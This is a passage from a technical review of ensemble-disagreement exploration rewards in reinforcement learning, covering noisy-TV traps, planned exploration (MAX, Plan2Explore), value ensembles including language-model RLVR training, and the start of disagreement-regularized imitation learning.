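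The coin-toss example extends to any noisy outcome. Suppose an agent has taken the same action in the same state $n$ times, and the outcomes had a fixed average plus noise of variance $s^2$. Each member trains on a bootstrap sample of the $n$ outcomes and predicts the average of its sample. The average of $n$ noisy outcomes has a variance of $s^2/n$, so

$$\text{disagreement} \approx \frac{s^2}{n}, \qquad \text{prediction error} \approx s^2 + \frac{2s^2}{n}.$$

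One of the two $s^2/n$ terms in the prediction error comes from the limited data and the other from the resampling. With $s^2 = 1$, the values are:

| Visits | Prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.19 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 0.001 |

Once the models' disagreement about one place is small enough, another place becomes more rewarding. Mavor-Parker and colleagues saw this in a small simulation in which an agent chose between a region with a predictable signal and a region of pure noise. The variance of the ensemble's predictions fell in both regions.

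Rewarding disagreement can also keep an agent from getting stuck on things that are not random but are too hard for its models to predict. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot playing with a bunch of keys, whose individual movements are nearly impossible to predict. Prediction error would stay high, but if the five models settle on the same poor prediction, their disagreement vanishes and the robot moves on. But the robot also leaves behaviour that a larger model could have learned, because disagreement doesn't measure bias.

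Bai and colleagues raise a related objection. If a road forks and travellers go left or right at random, a model trained to minimise squared error predicts the middle, where nobody goes. An ensemble of such models would come to agree on the middle, and the reward would fade before any of them had represented the two possible directions. Bai and colleagues instead give the dynamics model a random input that can stand for "left" or "right".

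### How long noise still holds the agent

Disagreement fades with repeated visits even in noisy places, but the number of visits needed is proportional to the noise variance. If one room has noise variance 1 and another has 0.01, reducing the disagreement to 0.001 takes about 1,000 visits to the first and 10 to the second. An agent that always goes where disagreement is highest would keep $s^2/n$, the noise variance divided by the number of visits, equal across rooms, so it would visit the noisier room 100 times as often.

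Noisy outcomes take more samples to average, so it makes sense for the agent to favour the noisier room somewhat. But to minimise the total squared error of the two estimated averages, it should divide its visits in proportion to the standard deviation $s$, which means 10 to 1. Rewarding the agent for how much the next visit would *reduce* the disagreement, roughly $s^2/n^2$, would produce that split. Dividing the disagreement by the predicted noise, as the Jensen-Rényi divergence in effect does, would give the two rooms the same reward after the same number of visits.

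In practice, disagreement may not fall to zero. A network that trains with a constant step size gives recent examples more weight, so its predictions keep shifting with the latest noise. For a running average that moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new outcome, the variance levels off near $\alpha s^2/2$. If the members train on different examples, this variance keeps them in disagreement. Reducing the step size over time would remove it but also slow the models' learning about new places.

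Bootstrapping is part of the reason noise affects disagreement. When all ensemble members train on the same outcomes, they fit the same noise, and Zanger, Wu and colleagues showed that in very wide networks this noise cancels out of the differences between members. Without resampling, disagreement should therefore depend less on how noisy a state is and more on how often the agent has visited it. Someone who expects the agent to be able to trigger strong noise has some reason to skip the bootstrap and rely on different starting weights, although none of the noisy-television experiments below isolates this choice.

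### Experiments with noise

The simplest test in Pathak and colleagues' paper uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 is always followed by another 0, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough training, a good exploration reward should be the same for both, because the agent has learned all it can about each. The reward based on prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, while the reward based on disagreement fell to almost zero for both.

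They next used a 3D maze in which the agent earned 1 point for reaching a fixed goal, in addition to its intrinsic reward. One version had a television on the wall, and the agent could change the channel to bring up a random image. Disagreement did about as well as prediction error without the television and better than prediction error with it.

In Atari games, the agents trained without seeing the score, which the researchers used only for evaluation afterwards. In the ordinary, nearly deterministic games, disagreement matched or slightly outperformed the alternatives in most cases. The researchers then added randomness through "sticky" actions, where the game repeats the agent's previous action half the time instead of carrying out the chosen one. Here disagreement outperformed the earlier methods, though in Pong it started slightly more slowly than prediction error. Disagreement did worse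 when estimated with dropout than with an ensemble.

Sticky actions are a weak test of the television problem. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that this randomness occurs whatever the agent does, so the agent can't seek it out. Game scores can also be a misleading measure of exploration. In the Atari game Bank Heist, banks move at random whenever the player's car leaves the maze and returns. An agent rewarded for prediction error learned to drive in and out repeatedly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues reported in the 2021 version of their paper that the agent's score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, while the share of the maze it covered fell sharply.

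### Televisions that defeat an ensemble

The 2022 paper also tested ensemble disagreement with a "noisy TV", a source of random observations, that the agent could control. In Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds with several rooms, one action replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for prediction error visited far fewer different states as a result, and random network distillation also did badly. The ensemble agent kept its advantage over an agent with no intrinsic reward.

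The results were different in Super Mario Bros and Space Invaders, where the researchers added an action that replaced the next frame with randomly chosen photographs. The ensemble agent got stuck on this action, as the other agents did. In Mario, it did considerably worse still when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels.

This may be because the $s^2/n$ argument applies to repeated visits to one state, whereas a television with many images keeps putting the agent in states it has never seen. The ensemble members tend to disagree about what follows an unfamiliar image, and the disagreement fades only if they learn to treat all the images alike. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also suspect that estimates of epistemic uncertainty break down when a trap contains many novel states, although they say the cause needs more study.

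A 2026 experiment found a similar pattern but is harder to interpret. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, used two 10 × 10 grids and 15 runs per method. In a maze with no randomness, the disagreement agent reached a perfect success rate at its peak, compared with 0.79 for the method they propose. In a grid of randomly moving butterflies, it caught 1.72 per episode, fewer than the 2.29 of an agent moving at random and the 3.47 of their method. But catching butterflies isn't the same as exploring. A caught butterfly no longer moves unpredictably, so an agent rewarded for disagreement may have a reason to avoid catching butterflies. The baselines also used their published default settings, which were not tuned to these grids.

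### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Another way to keep the agent from getting stuck at the television is to reward prediction error minus the part that learning cannot remove. This requires only one dynamics model, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues train to predict both the next state and how far off that prediction is likely to be, expressed as a variance. The reward is the squared error minus $\eta$ times the predicted variance, where $\eta$ is a weight. In Minigrid, Mario and Space Invaders, this agent kept exploring with a television present.

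The method's results depend on the uncertainty budget, a parameter that controls how readily the model attributes its errors to noise. In one set of Minigrid runs with a television, raising the budget from 0.1 to 1 reduced the number of new states the agent found from 92 to 5. Without the television, the same change reduced it only from 100 to 85. The predicted variances may also be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which matter most for exploration.

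Bhaskara and Wang (2026) derive a similar reward in *Curiosity-Critic* from a different starting point. They would ideally reward each training step for how much it improves the model's predictions on everything the agent has seen so far. Checking every past step each time would be too expensive, but the improvements add up in a convenient way. The error on a given transition after one update is also its error before the next, so the intermediate values cancel. What remains is the error when the agent visited minus the error at the end of training:

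$$r_t = E_{\text{visit}} - E_{\text{final}}.$$

Both terms are prediction errors on the same transition, the first from the model at the time of the visit and the second from the fully trained model. The second error is not known until training ends, so a separate network, the critic, estimates it. After each update of the dynamics model, the critic trains to predict the model's remaining error. This is easier than predicting the next state, because the critic only has to learn how unpredictable an outcome is.

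Their test was a 30 × 30 grid in which every cell displays 200 black or white pixels. On the left half, each cell always shows the same pattern. On the right half, the pattern is random at every visit. The agent starts at the boundary and has 35,000 steps. The measure is the model's final error on the left half, averaged over five runs:

| Exploration reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 |
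| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Reduction in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the dynamics model had finished learning. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement.

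The poor result for visit counts is relevant to ensembles because it shows that an agent can waste effort on noise even when its reward doesn't depend on noise. Bhaskara and Wang deliberately excluded ensembles and compared only rewards that need one dynamics model, so the experiment doesn't show that Curiosity-Critic beats disagreement. An ensemble might still struggle in this experiment, because the budget allows an average of only 39 visits per cell, and disagreement about noise takes longer than that to become small unless the models generalise across the random cells.

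*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) likewise argues that slow convergence lets noise dominate early exploration and waste large numbers of samples, and it calls robust exploration near noisy televisions an open problem. It proposes rewarding learning progress, the improvement in the model's predictions, because an unlearnable event produces none. Progress is hard to measure from single observations, which is why rewarding the reduction in error after one update did worse than random movement in Bhaskara and Wang's grid. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) look for a remedy in structural causal models, which describe each outcome as a fixed function of its causes and some hidden randomness.

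Disagreement is still a reasonable default for an agent that cannot trigger much randomness, and it has the advantage of direct gradients. The evidence favours estimating the noise explicitly when the agent can generate endless new images, although Curiosity-Critic has so far been tested only on a small grid.

### Disagreement among value estimates

Disagreement in a dynamics ensemble reflects uncertainty about anything that might happen, whether or not it affects the task, while disagreement in an ensemble of value functions reflects only uncertainty that bears on reward. A television that has no effect on the task should therefore cause no lasting disagreement among the value functions. However, before the agent has found any reward, the value functions disagree only because they were initialized differently.

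The best-known early example is Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband and three co-authors published in 2016. It trains several value functions on a shared store of experience, picks one at random at the start of each episode, and follows it until the end. The agent's behavior varies between episodes where the value functions disagree, though it receives no bonus for disagreement. Following one value function for a whole episode lets the agent carry out a long plan instead of switching plans at every step.

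That sharing can make individual members perform worse. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) compared ensembles of ten with single agents that had the same total amount of experience, using 55 Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. An ensemble member acting alone did worse than the single agent in most of the games and in three of the four robot tasks.

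At test time, the members of Bootstrapped DQN normally vote on each action, and this often made up for the loss. But in most of the games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its individual members did significantly worse than that agent. Lin and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit in those games comes from voting, not from better exploration, which earlier papers had credited.

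They suspected that the cause was where the data came from. In an ensemble of ten, each member generates only a tenth of the experience it learns from, so it rarely acts on its own mistaken predictions and corrects them. To test this, they trained pairs of agents on identical batches of data, one generating 90% of the experience and the other 10%. The second agent did much worse, and the gap was about as large as the one between the ensemble's members and a single agent.

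The remedies Lin and colleagues tried had mixed results. A larger store of experience helped in two of the robot tasks but generally not in the Atari games tested. Using fewer members or sharing more layers improved the individual members but reduced the benefit of voting. Training each member to predict the others' value functions as an extra task helped in both settings. The researchers also found signs that the ensemble's more varied experience was valuable in itself.

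This problem should mostly not affect the dynamics ensemble of Pathak and colleagues. Their method uses only one policy, which generates all its own experience, and a dynamics model can learn what an action does regardless of which policy chose it.

Value functions can also stop disagreeing too early. Furutanpey and Dustdar built an ensemble of five value heads and found that their disagreement had shrunk to about $10^{-7}$, far too small to guide exploration. They connect this to the heads learning from shared targets, and in practice their method relied on visit counts. In Bootstrapped DQN, each member computes targets from its own earlier estimates, which helps keep the members' estimates different.

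### Value ensembles in language-model training

Exploration is now also a problem in training language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. The model can learn only from solutions it happens to produce, and during training it often settles on a narrow set of approaches too soon.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) use disagreement among value estimates to address this in *CDE* (curiosity-driven exploration). They began with visit counts, grouping similar responses by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Most responses fell into the same few groups, so the counts barely distinguished different lines of reasoning.

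Their alternative starts from PPO, which trains a value function, or critic, alongside the language model to predict from a partial response whether the answer will be correct. Dai and colleagues give the critic several heads on a shared network and can train each head on a random subset of the responses. The bonus $B_t$ is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions. They add it to the advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better a choice turned out than the critic expected:

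$$A_t' = A_t + \omega \min\!\left(\frac{|A_t|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B_t\right).$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the bonus, $\kappa$ caps it at a fraction of the original advantage, and $\omega$ is a weight that can decrease during training. The cap is meant to keep the model from favoring unusual answers over correct ones.

Dai and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting with linear models, the standard deviation across heads estimates a standard count-based bonus. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, that bonus is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits, which matches the $s^2/n$ rule for the variance. In their experiments, the average disagreement fell steadily over training and was lower on the training questions than on two other sets of questions.

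They trained a model with 4 billion parameters and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 46.5 |
| PPO, 2 heads | 46.6 |
| PPO, 4 heads | 48.5 |
| PPO, 8 heads | 48.1 |
| PPO, 16 heads | 48.6 |
| GRPO | 48.2 |
| GRPO with a perplexity bonus | 50.6 |

Four heads gave a gain of 2 points, and adding more made little difference. Whether each head got half of the responses or all of them also made little difference, so the heads' starting weights seem to have provided enough variety here.

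The last two rows of the table are a reason for caution about value disagreement. GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, has no critic and scores each response by comparing it with other responses to the same question. The perplexity bonus rewards responses to which the model assigned low probability, so it needs no ensemble. It gained 2.4 points and gave the best result in the table. These differences are small and come from one small model, but they don't suggest that value disagreement is worth the added complexity, especially for developers who would have to add a critic to use it.

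How long the bonus lasts also matters. With the perplexity bonus at a constant weight, accuracy was 48.2, no better than without a bonus. Keeping the weight high early on and then abruptly removing the bonus produced the 50.6. Dai and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the multi-head critic, whose bonus shrinks on its own.

Work from 2026 has mostly looked for signals that require less computation. *LAD* (2026) objects that many bonuses based on uncertainty or disagreement need computationally intensive estimates or additional models, and changes the training objective so that the model keeps a wider range of responses. *ExTra* (2026) contrasts its method with multi-head critics and measures novelty by the distance between sentence embeddings, which requires no extra training. Dai and colleagues' finding that embeddings barely separated different lines of reasoning gives some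 reason to doubt this measure, although they tested coarse groupings of embeddings, not distances. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists other approaches, including bonuses for randomness in the model's choices, for rarely seen answers, and for high error in random network distillation.

Any such bonus changes what the model learns as well as what it tries. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) added a random-network-distillation bonus directly to a language model's reward. The model's responses became more diverse, but it scored lower on general-knowledge benchmarks than the model it started from. The paper's solution is to train two copies of the model. One copy, the explorer, receives the bonus and produces varied solutions. The other, the student, learns from the solutions that remain after failed ones are filtered out, then trains on correctness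 alone. The same arrangement could be used with a disagreement bonus, since the student would never receive it.

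## Planning towards disagreement inside a learned model

Suppose an agent knows a corridor well but has never opened the door at the far end. Its dynamics models predict the walk to the door reliably but disagree about what lies behind it. If the agent learns only from steps it has taken, it gets no reward for heading towards the door until it happens to open it. An agent that can plan simulates the walk with its models, finds the disagreement at the end, and heads for the door straight away.

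Shyam and colleagues call exploration reactive when the agent must find something new by chance before it can learn to return there, and active when it plans how to reach places it has never been. Reactive exploration also has a drawback they call over-commitment. By the time the policy has learned to return to a place, the models may have learned all they can about it, and the policy then has to unlearn that behavior.

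An agent with a world model does not necessarily explore actively. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot arm a world model and rewarded the arm for the model's prediction error, which could be computed only after each movement. When they measured this prediction error relative to its expected level and added it to a reward for hard-to-reconstruct images, the arm's vision model ended with 14.5% less error than with the image reward alone.

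### Why disagreement equals expected information gain

Planning requires a score for actions the agent has not yet tried. Shyam and colleagues treat exploration as a way to learn the dynamics, so they score an action by how much the agent can expect to learn about the dynamics from it.

Let $p(m)$ be the probability the agent gives to each plausible model $m$ of the environment. It takes an action and sees the next state $s'$, and Bayes' rule turns $p(m)$ into an updated belief $p(m \mid s')$. The information gain is the distance between the two beliefs, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

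$$\mathrm{IG}(s') = \sum_m p(m \mid s') \log \frac{p(m \mid s')}{p(m)}.$$

The agent doesn't know $s'$ in advance, so it averages over the outcomes its models predict, $p(s') = \sum_m p(m)\,p(s' \mid m)$:

$$u = \sum_{s'} p(s') \sum_m p(m \mid s') \log \frac{p(m \mid s')}{p(m)}.$$

Choosing an action reveals nothing about which model is right, so Bayes' rule gives $p(s')\,p(m \mid s') = p(m)\,p(s' \mid m)$. Substituting this both outside and inside the logarithm removes the updated belief:

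$$u = \sum_m p(m) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid m) \log \frac{p(s' \mid m)}{p(s')}.$$

Splitting the logarithm leaves the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions, which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

An agent might have two equally plausible models of a lever, one giving it a 0.9 chance of opening a gate and the other 0.1. If the gate opens, the agent's belief in the first model rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and if the gate stays shut, belief in the second model rises by the same amount. Either way, the agent gains 0.53 bits of information, which equals the divergence computed earlier for these two predictions.

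Like the variance reward, the divergence needs only predictions, so the agent can compute it in any state it can imagine.

### What a small ensemble leaves out

The equality holds when the average is over every plausible model, weighted by its probability. In practice, a few trained networks with equal weights replace the full set. Shyam and colleagues argue that this is justified because trained networks fit the data far better than random ones, so even a few represent the plausible models reasonably well.

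One loss is capacity, because the divergence among $M$ members cannot exceed $\log_2 M$ bits. As Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) point out in *CIG*, the agent can at most find out which member is right. The cap is 2.3 bits for five members and 5 bits for 32, whereas a building with 20 doors, each independently and equally likely to be locked or unlocked, has 20 bits of uncertainty. A single observation can use up the ensemble's capacity, leaving no disagreement to reward later in the same plan.

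Retraining reduces the problem of having only a few models. A strict Bayesian with five models would discard those that an observation contradicts and soon have one left. Ensemble methods instead retrain all five on the new data, so the models come to agree on that data but can still differ elsewhere.

Retraining does not help with possibilities that no network in the ensemble represents. If all five networks predict that a door is locked, the computed gain from trying it is zero, although the true gain may be large. An exploring agent whose networks wrongly agree may never collect the data that would correct them.

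### Model-Based Active Exploration

Shyam and colleagues built their algorithm, MAX, around an imaginary environment that starts from the agent's current real state. To produce each imagined step, MAX picks one ensemble member at random and uses its prediction. The reward for the step is the divergence among all the members. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Find a policy that earns as much reward as possible in the imaginary environment.
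2. Take an action from that policy in the real environment.
3. Add the observed transition to the data.
4. Retrain every member.

The first test of MAX was a chain of 50 states in which the agent moves left or right and each episode lasts 59 steps. In about half the states, the two actions are swapped, so always choosing "right" fails. The ensemble had only three members, trained on the same data from different starting weights. After three episodes of random actions, MAX planned by tree search, trying out many action sequences inside the models.

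MAX had tried every transition after about 15 episodes, while two reactive methods had covered about 40% of them after 60. One was Bootstrapped DQN. The other received a bonus for each new transition, based on an exact record of visits, so poor novelty estimates cannot explain its result. However, both baselines were designed to collect reward while they explore, whereas MAX only explores. MAX also needs more computation.

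The researchers then turned the leftmost state, next to the starting state, into a stochastic trap, where the agent stays or moves right with equal probability whatever it does. MAX still explored the chain but took longer, because the trap's noise kept the ensemble members in disagreement, and this nearby disagreement outweighed the weaker signal from the unexplored right-hand side.

The second environment was a U-shaped maze for a simulated four-legged robot. MAX used an ensemble of 32 members and trained its exploration policy from scratch every 25 steps to avoid over-commitment. It reached the far end in 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps, by which point the reactive methods were only about halfway. One of those methods used the same divergence as its reward but learned only from real experience, so its slower progress can be attributed to the lack of planning.

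None of the methods could use the models it learned while exploring the maze to plan a route there, even with larger models and longer training. Shyam and colleagues attribute this partly to errors that build up over long plans. Policies trained inside the learned models did work for a simpler simulated runner. Random exploration supplied enough data for running, but flipping required directed exploration, and planned exploration worked better for it than reactive exploration.

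MAX also adds up the information gain of the steps in a plan as if each were the only one, but taking one step changes how much the agent can learn from the next. Adding ensemble members would not fix this flaw. On the chain, the agent sometimes planned to go back and forth between two uncertain states instead of visiting many.

### Plan2Explore

MAX worked with short lists of numbers such as joint angles. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, extended planned exploration to camera images. Their method, Plan2Explore, explores without any task and learns tasks afterwards. The exploration phase repeats four steps:

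1. Train a world model on all the images and actions so far. An encoder compresses each image into features, and a recurrent network combines these with past actions into a compact state.
2. Train five small networks to predict the next image's features from the compact state and the action.
3. Train an exploration policy on trajectories imagined by the world model, with the variance of the five predictions as the reward.
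4. Run the policy in the real environment and add what it records to the data.

The exploration policy comes from Dreamer, an agent that learns entirely from imagined trajectories. A value function estimates the reward beyond the end of each imagined trajectory. Gradients flow back through the world model to the policy, extending the direct gradients of Pathak and colleagues from one step to many.

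Unlike MAX, Plan2Explore predicts future trajectories with one world model and uses the ensemble only to score them. This saves computation because the ensemble's five networks are small and don't generate trajectories. However, the agent can only plan to reach states that the world model can predict.

Sekar and colleagues use the variance of the predictions as an approximation to the divergence. The five networks' predictions all use the same fixed amount of noise, so their average entropy is constant and the divergence depends only on the entropy of the combined prediction. That entropy grows as the predictions move apart, and so does their variance.

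The agent receives each task as a reward function. It labels its stored experience with rewards, trains a network to predict them from the compact state, and trains a new policy in imagination. In the zero-shot test, it does this without further interaction. In the few-shot test, it also collects some episodes of the task.

Sekar and colleagues ran each method three times on simulated control tasks with a maximum score of 1,000. The zero-shot agents first explored for 3.5 million steps, and the few-shot agents explored for 1 million steps and then practised for 150,000. Dreamer received the task reward throughout and had the same total number of steps.

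| Agent | Zero-shot, average of 20 tasks | Few-shot, average of 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, with task reward | 695 | 700 |
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction error, trained in imagination | 489 | 538 |
| Random exploration | 342 | 155 |
| Disagreement, planning one step ahead | – | 259 |
| MAX, adapted to images | – | 210 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's score with no practice on the task and 92% with a little. The clearest evidence that planning helps comes from comparing two agents that were both rewarded for disagreement. Plan2Explore scored 644, while the agent with the shorter planner scored 259 because it could not aim for states more than one step away from its recorded experience.

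The evidence that disagreement works better than other rewards is weaker. An agent rewarded for prediction error scored 538 when it also trained in imagination, compared with 259 for disagreement without long plans. In the zero-shot test, it beat Plan2Explore on eight of the 20 tasks. Random exploration won on four, including all three tasks that involve spinning or turning an object with a finger. These environments contain little randomness, so they don't test the main advantage of disagreement over prediction error.

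The benefit of exploring without a task was clearest when the task changed. Dreamer was trained to make a simulated cheetah run forwards. When the researchers used its data to learn running backwards or flipping, it did about as badly as random exploration. Plan2Explore did well on all of these tasks.

### Counting the same discovery twice

Plan2Explore shares MAX's accounting problem. It typically imagines about 15 steps at a time and rewards each separately, so a plan can collect the full reward again and again for one uncertain corridor. Joseph and colleagues correct this by comparing the pattern of disagreement at each step with the patterns at earlier steps. Their reward is

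$$r_t = \log\left(K_{tt} + c - \mathbf{k}^\top \tilde{K}^{-1} \mathbf{k}\right).$$

Here $K_{tt}$ is the disagreement at step $t$, as in Plan2Explore, and $c$ is the noise level estimated from the ensemble's past errors. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ contains the similarities between the members' deviations at step $t$ and those at each earlier step, and $\tilde{K}$ contains the similarities among the earlier steps, with $c$ added along its diagonal. The last term is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps already account for.

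Suppose the disagreement is 1 at both steps of a two-step plan, and $c = 0.1$. The quantity inside the logarithm is 1.1 at the first step. At the second step, it falls to $1.1 - 1/1.1 = 0.19$ if the members deviate in exactly the same way as before, and stays at 1.1 if their deviations at the two steps are unrelated. The plan's reward is therefore higher when it visits two separate unknowns than when it visits the same one twice.

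Joseph and colleagues compared this reward with Plan2Explore and five other methods on 12 tasks, using the same world model and five runs each. In one set of connected rooms, it led to about ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore. It had no advantage on a small manipulation task that most methods explored quickly. In one maze, a reward for distance between visited states led to about twice as many successes as this reward did.

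Five of the 12 tasks included a noisy television that the agent could control. On the three grid-world versions, every method except the new reward and Plan2Explore dropped to almost no successes. Joseph and colleagues' claim that these two ensemble methods are immune by construction is too strong, because Mavor-Parker and colleagues' ensemble agents got stuck on such televisions in two video games, and Plan2Explore covered less of a robot maze with the television than without it.

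### Comparing rewards for building world models

A reward can lead an agent to many places and still leave it with a poor model for later tasks. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, put 24 intrinsic rewards into one Dreamer-based system and measured how well the resulting world models supported later tasks. Some of the mean gains across nine settings were:

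| Reward | Mean gain |
|---|---|
| Proto-RL (distance from similar states) | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up (random network distillation × novelty within the episode) | 23.8% |
| Random network distillation | 20.1% |
| Disagreement | 19.8% |
| MAX | 18.0% |
| Prediction error | 17.7% |
| CIG (Joseph and colleagues' reward) | 10.7% |

Plain disagreement, the simplest of the three ensemble rewards, did best, and the one that corrects for repeated discoveries did worst. This conflicts with Joseph and colleagues' results, although they used an older world model and mostly measured how much the agents explored. Plain disagreement looks like the safest of the three to use today, and random network distillation did equally well without an ensemble.

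The results depended strongly on the environment. When the input was joint positions, several methods built models that let the agent perform as well as an agent trained on the task reward. In Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, the best method's agent reached only 51% of the reward-trained agent's performance before practising the task.

With practice, prior exploration helped much more in Craftax. After 500,000 steps on the task, an agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. The second agent would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the exploration took 5 million steps, so the first agent used more experience in total. If exploration saved as many steps on later tasks, the total saved would exceed those 5 million after two tasks.

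Keller and colleagues also found that an agent can train too long in imagination. In Craftax, increasing the policy's imagined training from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved its score before practice but worsened its adaptation afterwards, and 500,000 updates worsened adaptation further. They suggest that the policy had become fixed on the parts of the game the model could already predict. On a simulated walking robot, more imagined training helped throughout.

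Other recent work offers weaker support for keeping the ensemble. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) added disagreement about predicted rewards to a newer version of Dreamer and reported modest gains. *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses no disagreement ensemble. Its agent imagines several action sequences from the same state and compares the spread of their predicted returns with the spread from repeating its own policy's sequence. This method matched or beat the strongest baseline on 15 of 18 tasks.

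### Learning to drive without a driving reward

Driving is a natural application because good driving rewards are hard to write. In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) applied the Plan2Explore recipe to a simulated car, with eight predictors and 500,000 steps of exploration. Apart from disagreement, the only signal was a penalty for sharp steering. With no training on a driving task, the car completed 64.5% of episodes without a collision or lane violation in the town where it had explored, and 64.1% in a new town.

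They then trained it for 10,000 steps on each task and compared it with a Dreamer agent that had trained on the task reward for 510,000 steps. The figures are success rates in the familiar town and the new one:

| Task | After exploration | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 96.1% / 100% | 64.5% / 64.1% |
| Collision avoidance | 66.1% / 83.1% | 73.7% / 98.0% |
| Both | 83.0% / 100% | 73.2% / 98.0% |

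The 10,000 steps leave out the 500,000 spent exploring, so the totals are equal, although Khanzada and Kwon present this as a large reduction in training steps. Dreamer's lane-following figures also match the exploring car's results from before task training to two decimal places, which suggests a mistake in one of the tables. If lane following is excluded, the exploring car was worse at avoiding collisions and better at the combined task.

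In a second paper named *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) ran a stricter test in December. They froze the whole agent before moving it to the new town, kept the world model's dynamics frozen during the 10,000 steps of task training, and compared disagreement with other exploration rewards using the same world model and number of steps. Disagreement transferred better to the new town than prediction error or random network distillation, and after task training its advantage was in avoiding collisions.

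### Looking for a goal that is out of sight

Planned exploration can also help an agent that already has a goal. A robot told to go to the fridge may start where it can't see the fridge. A model that predicts one future will place the fridge where it usually stood in the training data, so the robot may set off in the wrong direction.

Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, train a single world model that takes random noise as an extra input, so it can produce several possible futures for the same actions. The planner draws ten of them and chooses the actions with the lowest value of

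$$\text{distance to the goal} - \beta \times \text{variance of the ten futures},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the exploration bonus. The variance comes from one network's samples, not from separately trained members, so it measures how many outcomes the model considers possible and not how much it has left to learn. It is high for a hidden fridge, whose position the robot can discover by looking, but it would also stay high for a television showing random images.

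In a simulated kitchen, a planner that predicted a single future reached the fridge in 45% of 60 episodes. Predicting several futures raised this to 72%, and adding the disagreement bonus raised it to 80%. All of the gain from the bonus came from one of the four starting distances. The bonus helped most when less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, raising successes from one in six episodes to five in six. When the fridge was fully visible, successes fell slightly, from 21 of 22 to 19 of 22. These samples are small, but the pattern makes sense because exploring distracts the planner once the goal is in view.

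### Searching without training an exploration policy

All the learned exploration policies above are trained on a reward that changes as the models learn. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) argue that this wastes experience, and that an agent can find new places by search and learn a policy afterwards.

Their method runs many copies of a simulator in parallel. Each copy mostly repeats one randomly chosen action for a few steps. The method then picks the surviving copy with the highest score as the winner, breaking ties by uncertainty. Copies that have failed, for example by losing a life in a game, restart from the winner's state, and occasionally a whole group of copies does too. If every copy in a group fails, they all return to earlier saved states.

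The best trajectories then serve as demonstrations. Training starts the policy near the end of a trajectory and moves the starting point back towards the beginning as the policy improves.

Mhammedi and Cohan tested this on three Atari games known for being hard to explore, with sticky actions. The table compares average scores with those of Go-Explore, an earlier search method that explored without sticky actions, and an agent rewarded for random-network-distillation error:

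| Game | Search alone | Final policy | Go-Explore | Distillation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 98,249 | 196,312 | 43,791 | 8,152 |
| Pitfall! | 54,440 | 101,972 | 6,945 | −3 |
| Venture | 5,012 | 6,436 | 2,281 | 1,859 |

The search also estimated uncertainty with random network distillation, so the same signal produced much higher scores when it guided a search than when it served as a reward. On Montezuma's Revenge, exploration failed when the researchers stopped using uncertainty to choose the winner. Ensemble disagreement could replace random network distillation, since the search works with any uncertainty estimate that falls as the agent revisits a state.

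The search depends on returning to saved states, which is easy in a simulator and usually impractical on a physical robot. It also used aids such as a rule defining failure in each environment and, for the robot-hand tasks, an extra reward for first touching the right object.

A learned world model can return to any state it has represented, so the same search could in principle run inside one. The search's results would be only as good as the model's predictions, and disagreement may not reveal when those predictions are wrong. *Nothing to Disagree About* cites work in which disagreement can stay small while predictions differ from what the agent observes.

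## Keeping an imitator where cloned policies agree

Disagreement can also be used as a penalty to keep an imitating agent near its expert's demonstrations, as in Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (DRIL) by Brantley and colleagues. The agent has to train in the environment, but it doesn't need the task's reward or further help from the expert.

### From demonstrations to a reward

1. Train five policies by behaviour cloning, each on its own bootstrap sample of the demonstrations. These policies form the ensemble and never change again.
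2. For every state and action in the demonstrations, compute the variance of the probabilities that the five policies give to the action. Set a threshold $q$ at the 98th percentile of these variances.
3. Update the learner, which is a separate policy, with one step of behaviour cloning on a batch of demonstrations.
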